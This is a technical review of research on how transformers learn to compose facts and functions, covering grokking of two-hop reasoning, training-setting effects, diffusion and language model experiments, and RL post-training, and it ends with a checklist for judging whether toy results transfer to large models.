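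Wang and colleagues replaced one word in a question, recorded the network's activity on the altered question, and copied one piece of that activity into a run on the original question. How often the answer changed measures how much it depends on that piece. In the finished network, the lower layers look up the first fact and place the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. The upper layers, from the fifth on, combine the bridge entity with the second relation to look up the answer.

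This experiment shows why reading an entity from a layer isn't enough to establish that the network uses it. When grokking began, applying the output layer to the fifth layer's activity already revealed the bridge entity, but changing the activity there had little effect on the answer. The effect grew greatly during grokking. The experiment used training questions, which the network answered correctly throughout, so accuracy on them did not reveal that the mechanism was changing.

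Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each method has to store. Memorizing everything means storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-step answers. The two-stage circuit stores at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 items. Weight decay favours the method that stores less, and stronger weight decay did make grokking happen sooner.

The same account explains the failure on isolated facts. The upper layers have their own copy of the facts, and training does not reward storing a fact there if it never appears as the second step. Chains of functions in the direct format have the same problem, because they too can need a function at two depths. Two experiments support this explanation. When the researchers made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, the network slowly learned to combine isolated facts. An ordinary transformer also succeeded with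 isolated facts when it had to compare two entities' ages, because it could look up both ages in parallel in the same layers and needed only one copy of the facts.

### When a readable bridge entity is not in use

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, separated questions by which of the two facts was isolated. They found a third phase, in which the network learned to use an isolated fact in the first step when the second step used a paired fact. It never learned to use an isolated fact in the second step, and it also failed to use a paired fact there if training had used that fact only in the first step.

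The table shows how often a readout of the fifth layer gave the right bridge entity:

| Phase | Bridge from a paired fact | Bridge from an isolated fact | New two-step questions the network can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 67.7% | hardly any |
| 2 | 98.8% | 81.3% | paired fact, then paired fact |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.8% | also isolated fact, then paired fact |

In phase 1, the bridge entity was nearly always readable, but the network couldn't use it to answer new questions. It was readable because of the format of the data. A transformer can't look ahead, so its activity at the words "Barack, wife" is the same whether the question ends there or continues with "born". Training on the single fact therefore makes "Michelle" readable in the two-step question too, even if the network doesn't use it there.

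Ye and colleagues used a stricter form of patching to test whether the network could use the intermediate answer. For example, they might copy the activity for "Barack, wife" into a question about the employer of Marie's sister. If the network then names Michelle's employer, the copied activity carried "Michelle" in a form that a different second step could use. Any other change in the answer would not count. The patch succeeded mainly in the middle layers at the first relation, and almost never in phase 1.

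They also found that activity for the same bridge entity became more similar across different starting points as accuracy rose. They regard this clustering as necessary but not sufficient. In larger networks, the clustering levelled off early while accuracy kept rising.

### What the late circuit adds

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether the long wait produces a better network. Their dataset was the same size as Wang and colleagues', with 40,000 facts, 2,000 of them isolated, but their transformers shared weights across layers. These networks fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. The bridge entity became readable in questions about isolated facts over the next 200,000 steps, but the answers became reliably correct only after a million.

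Another network's training also included two-step questions that used each isolated fact in both positions. Within 300,000 training steps, the bridge entity could be read inside the network whenever it answered a test question correctly. This network was later about as good at learning new facts as the one trained for a million steps. He and colleagues conclude that grokking gradually brings rarely practised facts into an existing reasoning path, rather than creating a new way of reasoning.

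A third network was trained with extra questions that used isolated facts only in the second step. Its accuracy curve looked like grokking, but the researchers couldn't read the bridge entity from its middle layers. They call this "fake" grokking.

In a test of transfer, the networks were fine-tuned on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old facts and the two-step questions that could be built from those old facts. The networks with the circuit could use a new fact in the first step almost at once. When the new fact was needed in the second step, they found the right bridge entity but still failed to answer correctly. To succeed, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples. The "fake" network memorized the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

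The conclusion about identical paths rests on readouts, and the phase 1 results show that being able to read information out of a network is weak evidence that the network uses it. Failing to read out a bridge entity also does not prove that the network has none, since it could be stored in another format. The difference in transfer is better evidence that the "fake" network works differently. A drawback of the faster training is that it required extra questions about the facts in the test.

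The failure in the second step shows that sharing weights doesn't fully solve the problem. The first lookup produces the bridge entity as internal activity, and the second lookup has to use that activity as its input. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds the same weakness and proposes running the same layers repeatedly, so that the format the first lookup produces matches the one the second needs.

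Results with such looped networks vary. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), where 5% of the facts were isolated, sharing weights was enough for networks to begin combining those facts. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a looped network remained far from perfect, especially on isolated facts, which made up half of its 10,000 facts. That larger share may partly explain the weaker result, since Ye and colleagues' ordinary transformers reached phase 3 with 20% isolated facts but not with 50% or 70%.

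### Initial weights and weight decay

Training settings can also determine whether a network reuses components. In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to apply two operations to a number in sequence and give only the final result. The four possible operations were add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. Training included 14 of the 16 ordered pairs, leaving out "subtract 2, subtract 8" and its reverse.

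They varied weight decay and the size of the random starting weights, whose standard deviation was 1/d^γ for a layer with d inputs. With 768 inputs, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 shrinks it from 0.036 to 0.005. At a fixed, weak weight decay, there were three outcomes:

- With large starting weights, the network did poorly even on new examples of the trained pairs.
- With medium ones, it handled the trained pairs but failed on the withheld ones. Towards the smaller end of this range, it gave the same wrong answer for both orders of the withheld pair.
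- With small ones, it handled the withheld pairs too.

Stronger weight decay pushed networks in the same direction as smaller starting weights.

No training pair subtracts 10, so this is another exception to Pruthi and colleagues' conclusion that direct networks fail on new end-to-end functions. But it is an easier case than two bijections, because all four operations are shifts along the number line and a network can add them up in any order.

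Zhang and colleagues looked for intermediate results by blocking information about the second operation. Inputs with the same first result, such as 23 + 5 and 30 − 2, then produced similar activity in the networks that generalized, but mostly not in those that had memorized pairs. The researchers take this as a sign of step-by-step computation. But a network that added the starting number and both shifts at once would produce the same pattern, so the test is better evidence against memorized pairs than for a particular order of steps.

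The researchers also measured how many directions a weight matrix A effectively uses by computing its stable rank, ‖A‖F²/‖A‖₂², which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. Three equal singular values give a stable rank of 3, while values of 3, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.02. The networks that generalized had the lowest stable ranks. This is only a correlation, but the idea that small starting weights favour simple rules also led to a successful prediction. When the researchers changed the answers for some pairs so that they broke the rule, networks with small starting weights took longer to fit the data as the number of exceptions grew, while networks with large starting weights took about the same time however many there were.

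Smaller starting weights also fixed the image generator that drew small triangles instead of small circles in Okawa and colleagues' adversarial experiment. The four training classes in that experiment fit two rules equally well, and in such cases the starting weights can determine which rule a network learns. Combined with strong weight decay, small starting weights also improved scores on the "turn left" test in SCAN and on new combinations in COGS. On COGS, networks with these settings did better on new combinations than networks without them, even when both scored above 99% on familiar ones.

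These behavioural results come from changing the training settings directly, so they are good evidence that the settings matter. The explanation of why they matter is based on small networks and artificial data. Zhang and colleagues warn that a stronger preference for rules may make a network worse at memorizing facts, which follow no rule.

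## Judging whether a toy result holds for large pretrained models

Small transformers combined functions far better when they wrote out every step. Someone who says that large language models work the same way could mean any of three things:

1. **Same behaviour.** A large model also combines skills better when it writes out the steps.
2. **Same cause.** It does so because answering in a single pass would require a second copy of some functions in later layers.
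3. **Same numbers.** For chains of L functions, the direct format needs about L times as many training chains.

Testing the large model's answers can support the first claim. Testing the second requires an experiment that changes the supposed cause inside the large model or in its data, and testing the third requires counting the relevant examples in its training set.

Okawa and colleagues offer their observations as hypotheses to test in large generative models. They write that the observations "should not be considered definitive conclusions that can be directly transferred" to those models.

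### Photographs of faces

Both teams that trained diffusion models on coloured shapes repeated part of the work on natural images, the celebrity photographs in CelebA. They still trained the models from scratch, so they knew which labelled combinations they had withheld.

Okawa and colleagues describe their match as partial. Besides the class that appeared too early, some classes never reached full accuracy in the time available. The effect of rarity matched more closely. The model was slower to learn men, the rarer group, and the delay grew with concept distance. They therefore advise developers to keep training after a model has fitted its training set, because it may get the rarer group right only later.

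Park and colleagues found a more striking case when they withheld images of women wearing hats from training. After two million training steps, an ordinary prompt for this class still produced mostly women without hats. But when the researchers strengthened the relevant concepts inside the network, it produced women with hats from about step 500,000 onward. The same intervention had failed earlier in training, so its success depends on what the network has learned.

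This is good evidence that a hidden capability can also occur with natural images, but the delay before ordinary prompts worked was very different. In the circle runs where ordinary prompts worked at all, they began to work about a third later than the interventions. With hats, the delay was at least four times as long as the time the intervention had needed.

The cause is also less certain. In the circle experiment, the network learned a concept faster if it changed the pixels more. But Park and colleagues report that the model trained on faces learned to generate the withheld combination of gender and smiling, but not women with hats, even though a hat changes more pixels than a smile. Differences in how often smiles and hats appear, or in how much hats vary, might explain this, but the experiment didn't separate them.

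Fully trained image generators behave similarly, but there is even less evidence about why. Okawa and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for animals in unusual colours. It managed lizards and goldfish, but for a panda it changed the background or the lighting instead. They suspect that its training images never showed pandas in different colours, which someone could check by searching those images. Park and colleagues point to earlier work in which larger versions of an image generator learned to draw first an astronaut, then a horse, and finally the astronaut riding the horse. Given "blue square apple", another generator got the apple right first, then the colour, and finally the shape. Both learned one concept at a time, as the small models did. But the small model in Park and colleagues' comparison learned shape before colour, so the order doesn't carry over.

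### Text and images from the web

Favero and colleagues tested whether models trained on natural data also learn local rules before global ones. They trained a text diffusion model with about 165 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of web pages. They then measured how strongly words in its output depended on each other at various distances.

Up to about 70 million training tokens, the generated words were statistically unrelated to one another. At 100 million, the output was still incoherent ("In popular spokesman typeted in diversity adventure allow price"). At a billion, neighbouring words fitted together but the sentences made little sense, and at 10 billion the text stayed on topic for longer. The distance over which words depended on one another grew with the number of training tokens.

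For images, the team trained a model with about 120 million parameters on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. They ran the generated and real images through a separate classifier, whose early layers respond to local details and whose later layers respond to whole objects. The generated images came to match real ones in the early layers before the later ones. By step 10,000, the model could draw plausible parts of objects but not whole scenes. It was still on its first pass through the data, so it hadn't learned those parts by seeing the same photographs repeatedly.

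The order of learning in two kinds of natural data therefore matches the order in the artificial grammar. The evidence that the cause is the same is weaker. In the theory, a network groups interchangeable phrases and then learns patterns among the groups. But nearby words usually depend on each other more than distant ones do, so even a program that only counted pairs of words, without grouping anything, would detect the short-range links first. Looking for the groups inside the trained model would be a better test of the cause.

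The numbers can't apply to large pretrained models because the formula requires a fixed number of synonyms per symbol, which English doesn't have. The experiment also withheld no combinations from training, so it is evidence about the order of learning, not about compositional generalization.

### Programs that do the same thing

Pruthi and colleagues repeated their test for composition equivalence on a pretrained model by fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on their string functions. As in their small transformers, accuracy in the direct format was low when no test chain had an equivalent in training, and it rose as more test chains had one. This shows that pretraining doesn't remove the effect, but the task is still artificial.

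The second test used real programs from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from people's solutions to problems on coding websites. The model reads a program and an input and must predict the output. Different solutions to one problem compute the same function, so they are composition equivalent even if their code differs. The researchers took nine functions with six programs each. For some functions, they added four of the six programs to Llama3-8B's fine-tuning data and tested the model on the remaining programs. They kept the total amount of data the same.

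Accuracy rose substantially on functions whose programs were in the fine-tuning data and barely changed on the others. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this, so the model wasn't just associating a name with certain outputs. The function "distanceTraveled" was almost impossible for the model without equivalent programs. Accuracy on "minLength" improved even without them, perhaps because a similar function appeared under a different name.

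The behaviour therefore carries over, at least in models of this size that answer directly, but it is harder to say whether the cause is the same. The real programs differ in length, structure and the libraries they use, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence is the only reason for the gap. Fine-tuning also made only one pass through the data and adjusted only the attention parts of the network. The experiment measures what this training added, so the model may be able to learn more about running unfamiliar programs than the results show.

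### Matching patterns inside a large model

Minegishi and colleagues compared the internals of their small analogy network with those of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Their prompts described two groups of made-up entities with the same relations, then asked for the counterpart of one entity in the other group. The prompt contains all the rules of the puzzle, so Gemma's weights don't change.

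The researchers measured how close the internal vectors of matching entities were, using what they call the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the vector for entity i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if entities i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. In the small network, the energy fell during training, before the network could complete analogies. In Gemma, it fell from layer to layer, and the probability of the right answer rose in the same late layers. The patterns were similar in Llama models and on a benchmark of natural-language analogies.

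The small network was learning to make analogies, while Gemma was using an ability it already had. To show that large models acquire the ability in the same way, researchers would have to measure the energy at a series of training checkpoints.

The match is only correlational evidence even about how the finished model works, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. The energy also falls if all the vectors shrink or move closer together, and the right answer usually becomes readable in late layers whatever the task. Researchers could address the first problem by measuring the energy for mismatched entities too. To address the second, they could push the counterparts apart and see whether the model then gives the wrong answer.

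### Teaching invented functions to pretrained models

Experimenters who teach a pretrained model invented functions know that combinations of those functions are new to it, even if they don't know what else it was trained on. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used this approach to test whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new skills or only brings out old ones. They conclude that models can acquire new skills by composing old ones. The ability to compose also transferred to a second task on which the model had not practised composition, provided that it already knew that task's component skills. They saw neither effect when they used the same data for ordinary next-token training.

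Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, took 24 string functions from that work and added ten "routing mechanisms", which determine which earlier results each step receives. For example, the third step might use only the first result, or the first and second joined together. This makes the task less restricted than a straight chain. They first fine-tuned a model on written solutions to three-step problems, then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding only the correct final string.

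Starting from the same fine-tuned model, they compared two kinds of practice:

| Reinforcement learning on | Accuracy on unseen four-step problems |
|---|---|
| nothing (fine-tuned model only) | 4.8% |
| single modules | 14.8% |
| three-step problems | 42.6% |

This agrees with the result from the small transformers that couldn't compose functions after training on single functions alone. Another experiment left out eight functions during reinforcement learning. Practising those functions singly helped little with longer problems, but practising combinations that contained them restored much of the lost accuracy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same asymmetry, and also that practice on combined tasks improved the individual skills.

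Kong and colleagues explain their results by saying that reinforcement learning breaks solutions into reusable parts. Training on three-step problems raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points, as one would expect if the model had separated the parts. But the researchers didn't look for these parts inside the network.

Their evidence from released models is weaker. They divided solutions to 643 maths problems into named steps and compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained for longer reasoning. The version trained for longer reasoning used a greater variety of two- and three-step sequences. However, the two models may differ in more than reinforcement learning, and longer solutions can contain more distinct sequences.

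#### Whether some examples of composition must come first

*Select and Improve* (2026) reaches a different conclusion from Yuan and colleagues about how much a model can learn from rewards alone. It trained models on chains of arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked well if the model had first trained on written solutions to two-part problems. Without that earlier training, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part alone.

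Shin and colleagues found a similar contrast with chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. Brief training on compositions reached about 40% with all 21 functions and 48% with the 11 that preserve string length. Reinforcement learning then raised these scores to about 50% and 61%, with half the training budget of the runs that used reinforcement learning alone.

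The different starting points may explain the disagreement. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, so a model must sometimes succeed on its own before it can improve. A model that already combines skills occasionally may therefore seem to acquire the ability during training, while a slightly weaker model may not learn it at all.

Reinforcement learning can do more than make existing solutions more common. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used a transformer whose pretraining data was fully known. After reinforcement learning, it solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even when given many more attempts.

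#### From string functions to mathematics

The results on mathematics are mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models pairs of mathematical skills separately. Accuracy on the individual skills often exceeded 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that needed both. If success on each skill were independent, a model that scored 69% on both would solve about 48% of the combined problems.

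*Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on pairs of maths problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. It then tested them on chains of three:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy after practice on single problems | After practice on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

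A chain of three problems specifies which problem to solve next, while a problem in *OMEGA* may require the model to work out how to combine two methods. A model could also succeed on the chains mostly because it has learned to keep going for longer.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, point out that researchers often confuse combining skills in new ways with solving longer problems. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and classified the solutions by structure. For example, (a + b) × (c − d) is balanced, while a + (b × (c − d)) is right-heavy because most of its operations are on the right. Models learned shallow, balanced structures before deep, unbalanced ones, and continued to struggle with right-heavy expressions even when these were no deeper than others. They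 also succeeded with more numbers than in training and with structures they hadn't practised. Difficulty therefore doesn't depend on length alone, which agrees with the results on small transformers.

### The dispute over chain-of-thought reasoning

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from small models. They argue that written reasoning in language models reproduces patterns from training and breaks down even under moderate changes.

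Their main experiment has two functions. Function A moves every letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, and function B moves the first letter of the string to the end. "APPLE" becomes "NCCYR" under A and "PPLEA" under B. The researchers trained transformers to write the intermediate result and then the answer, and tested them on a missing two-step chain:

| Training chains | Test chain | Correct reasoning | Correct answer |
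|---|---|---|---|
| AA, AB, BA | BB | 100% | 0.01% |
| AB, BA, BB | AA | 100% | 0.01% |
| AB | BA | 0% | 100% |
| BA | AB | 0% | 100% |

The last two rows are a clear case of composition equivalence. A changes letters and B changes positions, so their order doesn't affect the result. The network followed the steps of the chain it had learned and reached the right answer using the wrong steps. This supports the researchers' warning that a correct answer doesn't prove that the written reasoning is correct.

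The first two rows are much weaker evidence against composition, because their training data fit more than one rule. In the first row, BA is the only training chain that begins with B, so the network could learn either "apply the named function" or "after B, always apply A". The second rule would get the first step of BB right and the second step wrong, which is what happened. The second row has the same problem with A and B exchanged.

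Training covers three out of four possible chains, but no function has more than two partners. The earlier step-by-step transformers needed only about 3% of the possible chains, because those chains included each function in many different combinations. Zhao and colleagues found that networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters behaved alike. They take this as a sign that their conclusion is general, but a larger network can't learn a distinction that its training data don't contain.

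After training on strings of four letters, the networks also failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. They failed on chains with more or fewer steps than those in training, too. Other small transformers have also done poorly at unfamiliar lengths.

Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem. If the loss never exceeds B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

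test loss ≤ training loss + 2B·Δ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

where n is the number of training examples and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A test made up entirely of held-out compositions has no overlap with training, so Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. But the loss can't exceed B anyway. The theorem is therefore compatible with both perfect composition and complete failure.

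Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same tasks as their small models and saw similar trends. This shows that narrow training data can produce a narrow skill even in a model with 14 billion parameters, but not that the reasoning these models learned in pretraining, from far more varied text, is equally narrow. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure how far a question lies from the training data of a commercial model. Without that measurement, anyone can explain a success by saying the question was close to the training data and a failure by saying it was far away.

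Experiments with more varied training suggest the opposite. Kong and colleagues trained models only on three-step problems, and reinforcement learning still improved performance on unseen problems of up to eight steps, although accuracy fell with length. In the mirage experiment, the model generally learned the missing kind of chain quickly when it made up just 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. The results support the narrower claim that written steps don't guarantee composition when training shows the components in too few combinations.

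### Predictions about scale

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal's 2023 theory that links texts to skills at random, gives a reason to expect larger models to combine skills better. Suppose a model makes comprehension errors on 10% of short texts and a larger one makes them on 5%. Two texts joined together need about twice as many skills, and the larger model will make errors on at most 5% + 5% = 10% of these pairs. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the number of skills a model can combine with the same reliability.

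With 1,000 skills, there are about 8 trillion possible sets of five. If training can't include most of them, a model that handles typical sets must do more than recall them. But the argument depends on texts mixing skills at random. It doesn't cover combinations that are missing for a systematic reason, such as blue pandas, and it doesn't explain how a network combines skills.

Researchers can test some of the other predictions on public training checkpoints. If a composition needs all its components, it shouldn't appear before the slowest of them, and this was the usual order in the language models that Liu, Sun and colleagues tracked. The multiplicative hypothesis also implies that accuracy on the composition should follow the product of the component accuracies. Testing this requires accuracy curves for the composition and each component from the same checkpoints, not just the point when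 each passes a threshold.

To test percolation, researchers would have to know which pairs of words or facts had appeared in the training data by each checkpoint, which is possible only if the model's developers publish that data and its order. They would also have to decide which words belong to the same class, which is difficult because natural classes overlap.

The direct-format results are the hardest to apply to current models, which often write long reasoning before they answer. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) states in its title a limit that we would expect from the small networks, which couldn't use a fact in the second step of a question if training had never used it there. To measure this in a frontier model, a researcher would have to turn off written reasoning, including any hidden from the user. The model should know both facts separately,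 and the questions should link facts that don't appear together in its training data. A score from an older or smaller model can't replace this test, because model size and training have both changed.

### A checklist for accepting a transfer claim

1. Decide whether the claim concerns behaviour, cause or numbers, and ask for evidence of that kind.
2. Find out how the researchers know that the large model's test combinations are new. They can search public training data or teach the model invented functions. A question that merely looks unusual isn't enough.
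3. Check that both models answer in the same format. A small network's failure in the direct format doesn't predict the failure of a large model that writes out its steps.
4. Compare how many different contexts each component appears in, not just the percentage of combinations in training.
5. Look for a simpler rule that fits the small model's training data equally well. If there is one, the failure may be due to the data and not to a limit of neural networks.
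6. If the researchers fine-tuned the large model, look at its accuracy beforehand, measured over many attempts. Otherwise, it's unclear what the training added.
7. Ask what the proposed cause predicts that a rival explanation doesn't. Many theories predict that local patterns come before global ones.
8. Before accepting a cause, look for an experiment that changes it in the large model and changes the result as predicted. A similar-looking internal pattern is only a reason to run that experiment.
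9. Before using a formula, measure every quantity in it for the large model. If a quantity has no clear meaning in natural data, the formula can't predict a number.
10. Check the sizes, model families and dates. A trend from 1 to 14 billion parameters is better evidence than a single model, but a frontier model still needs its own test.
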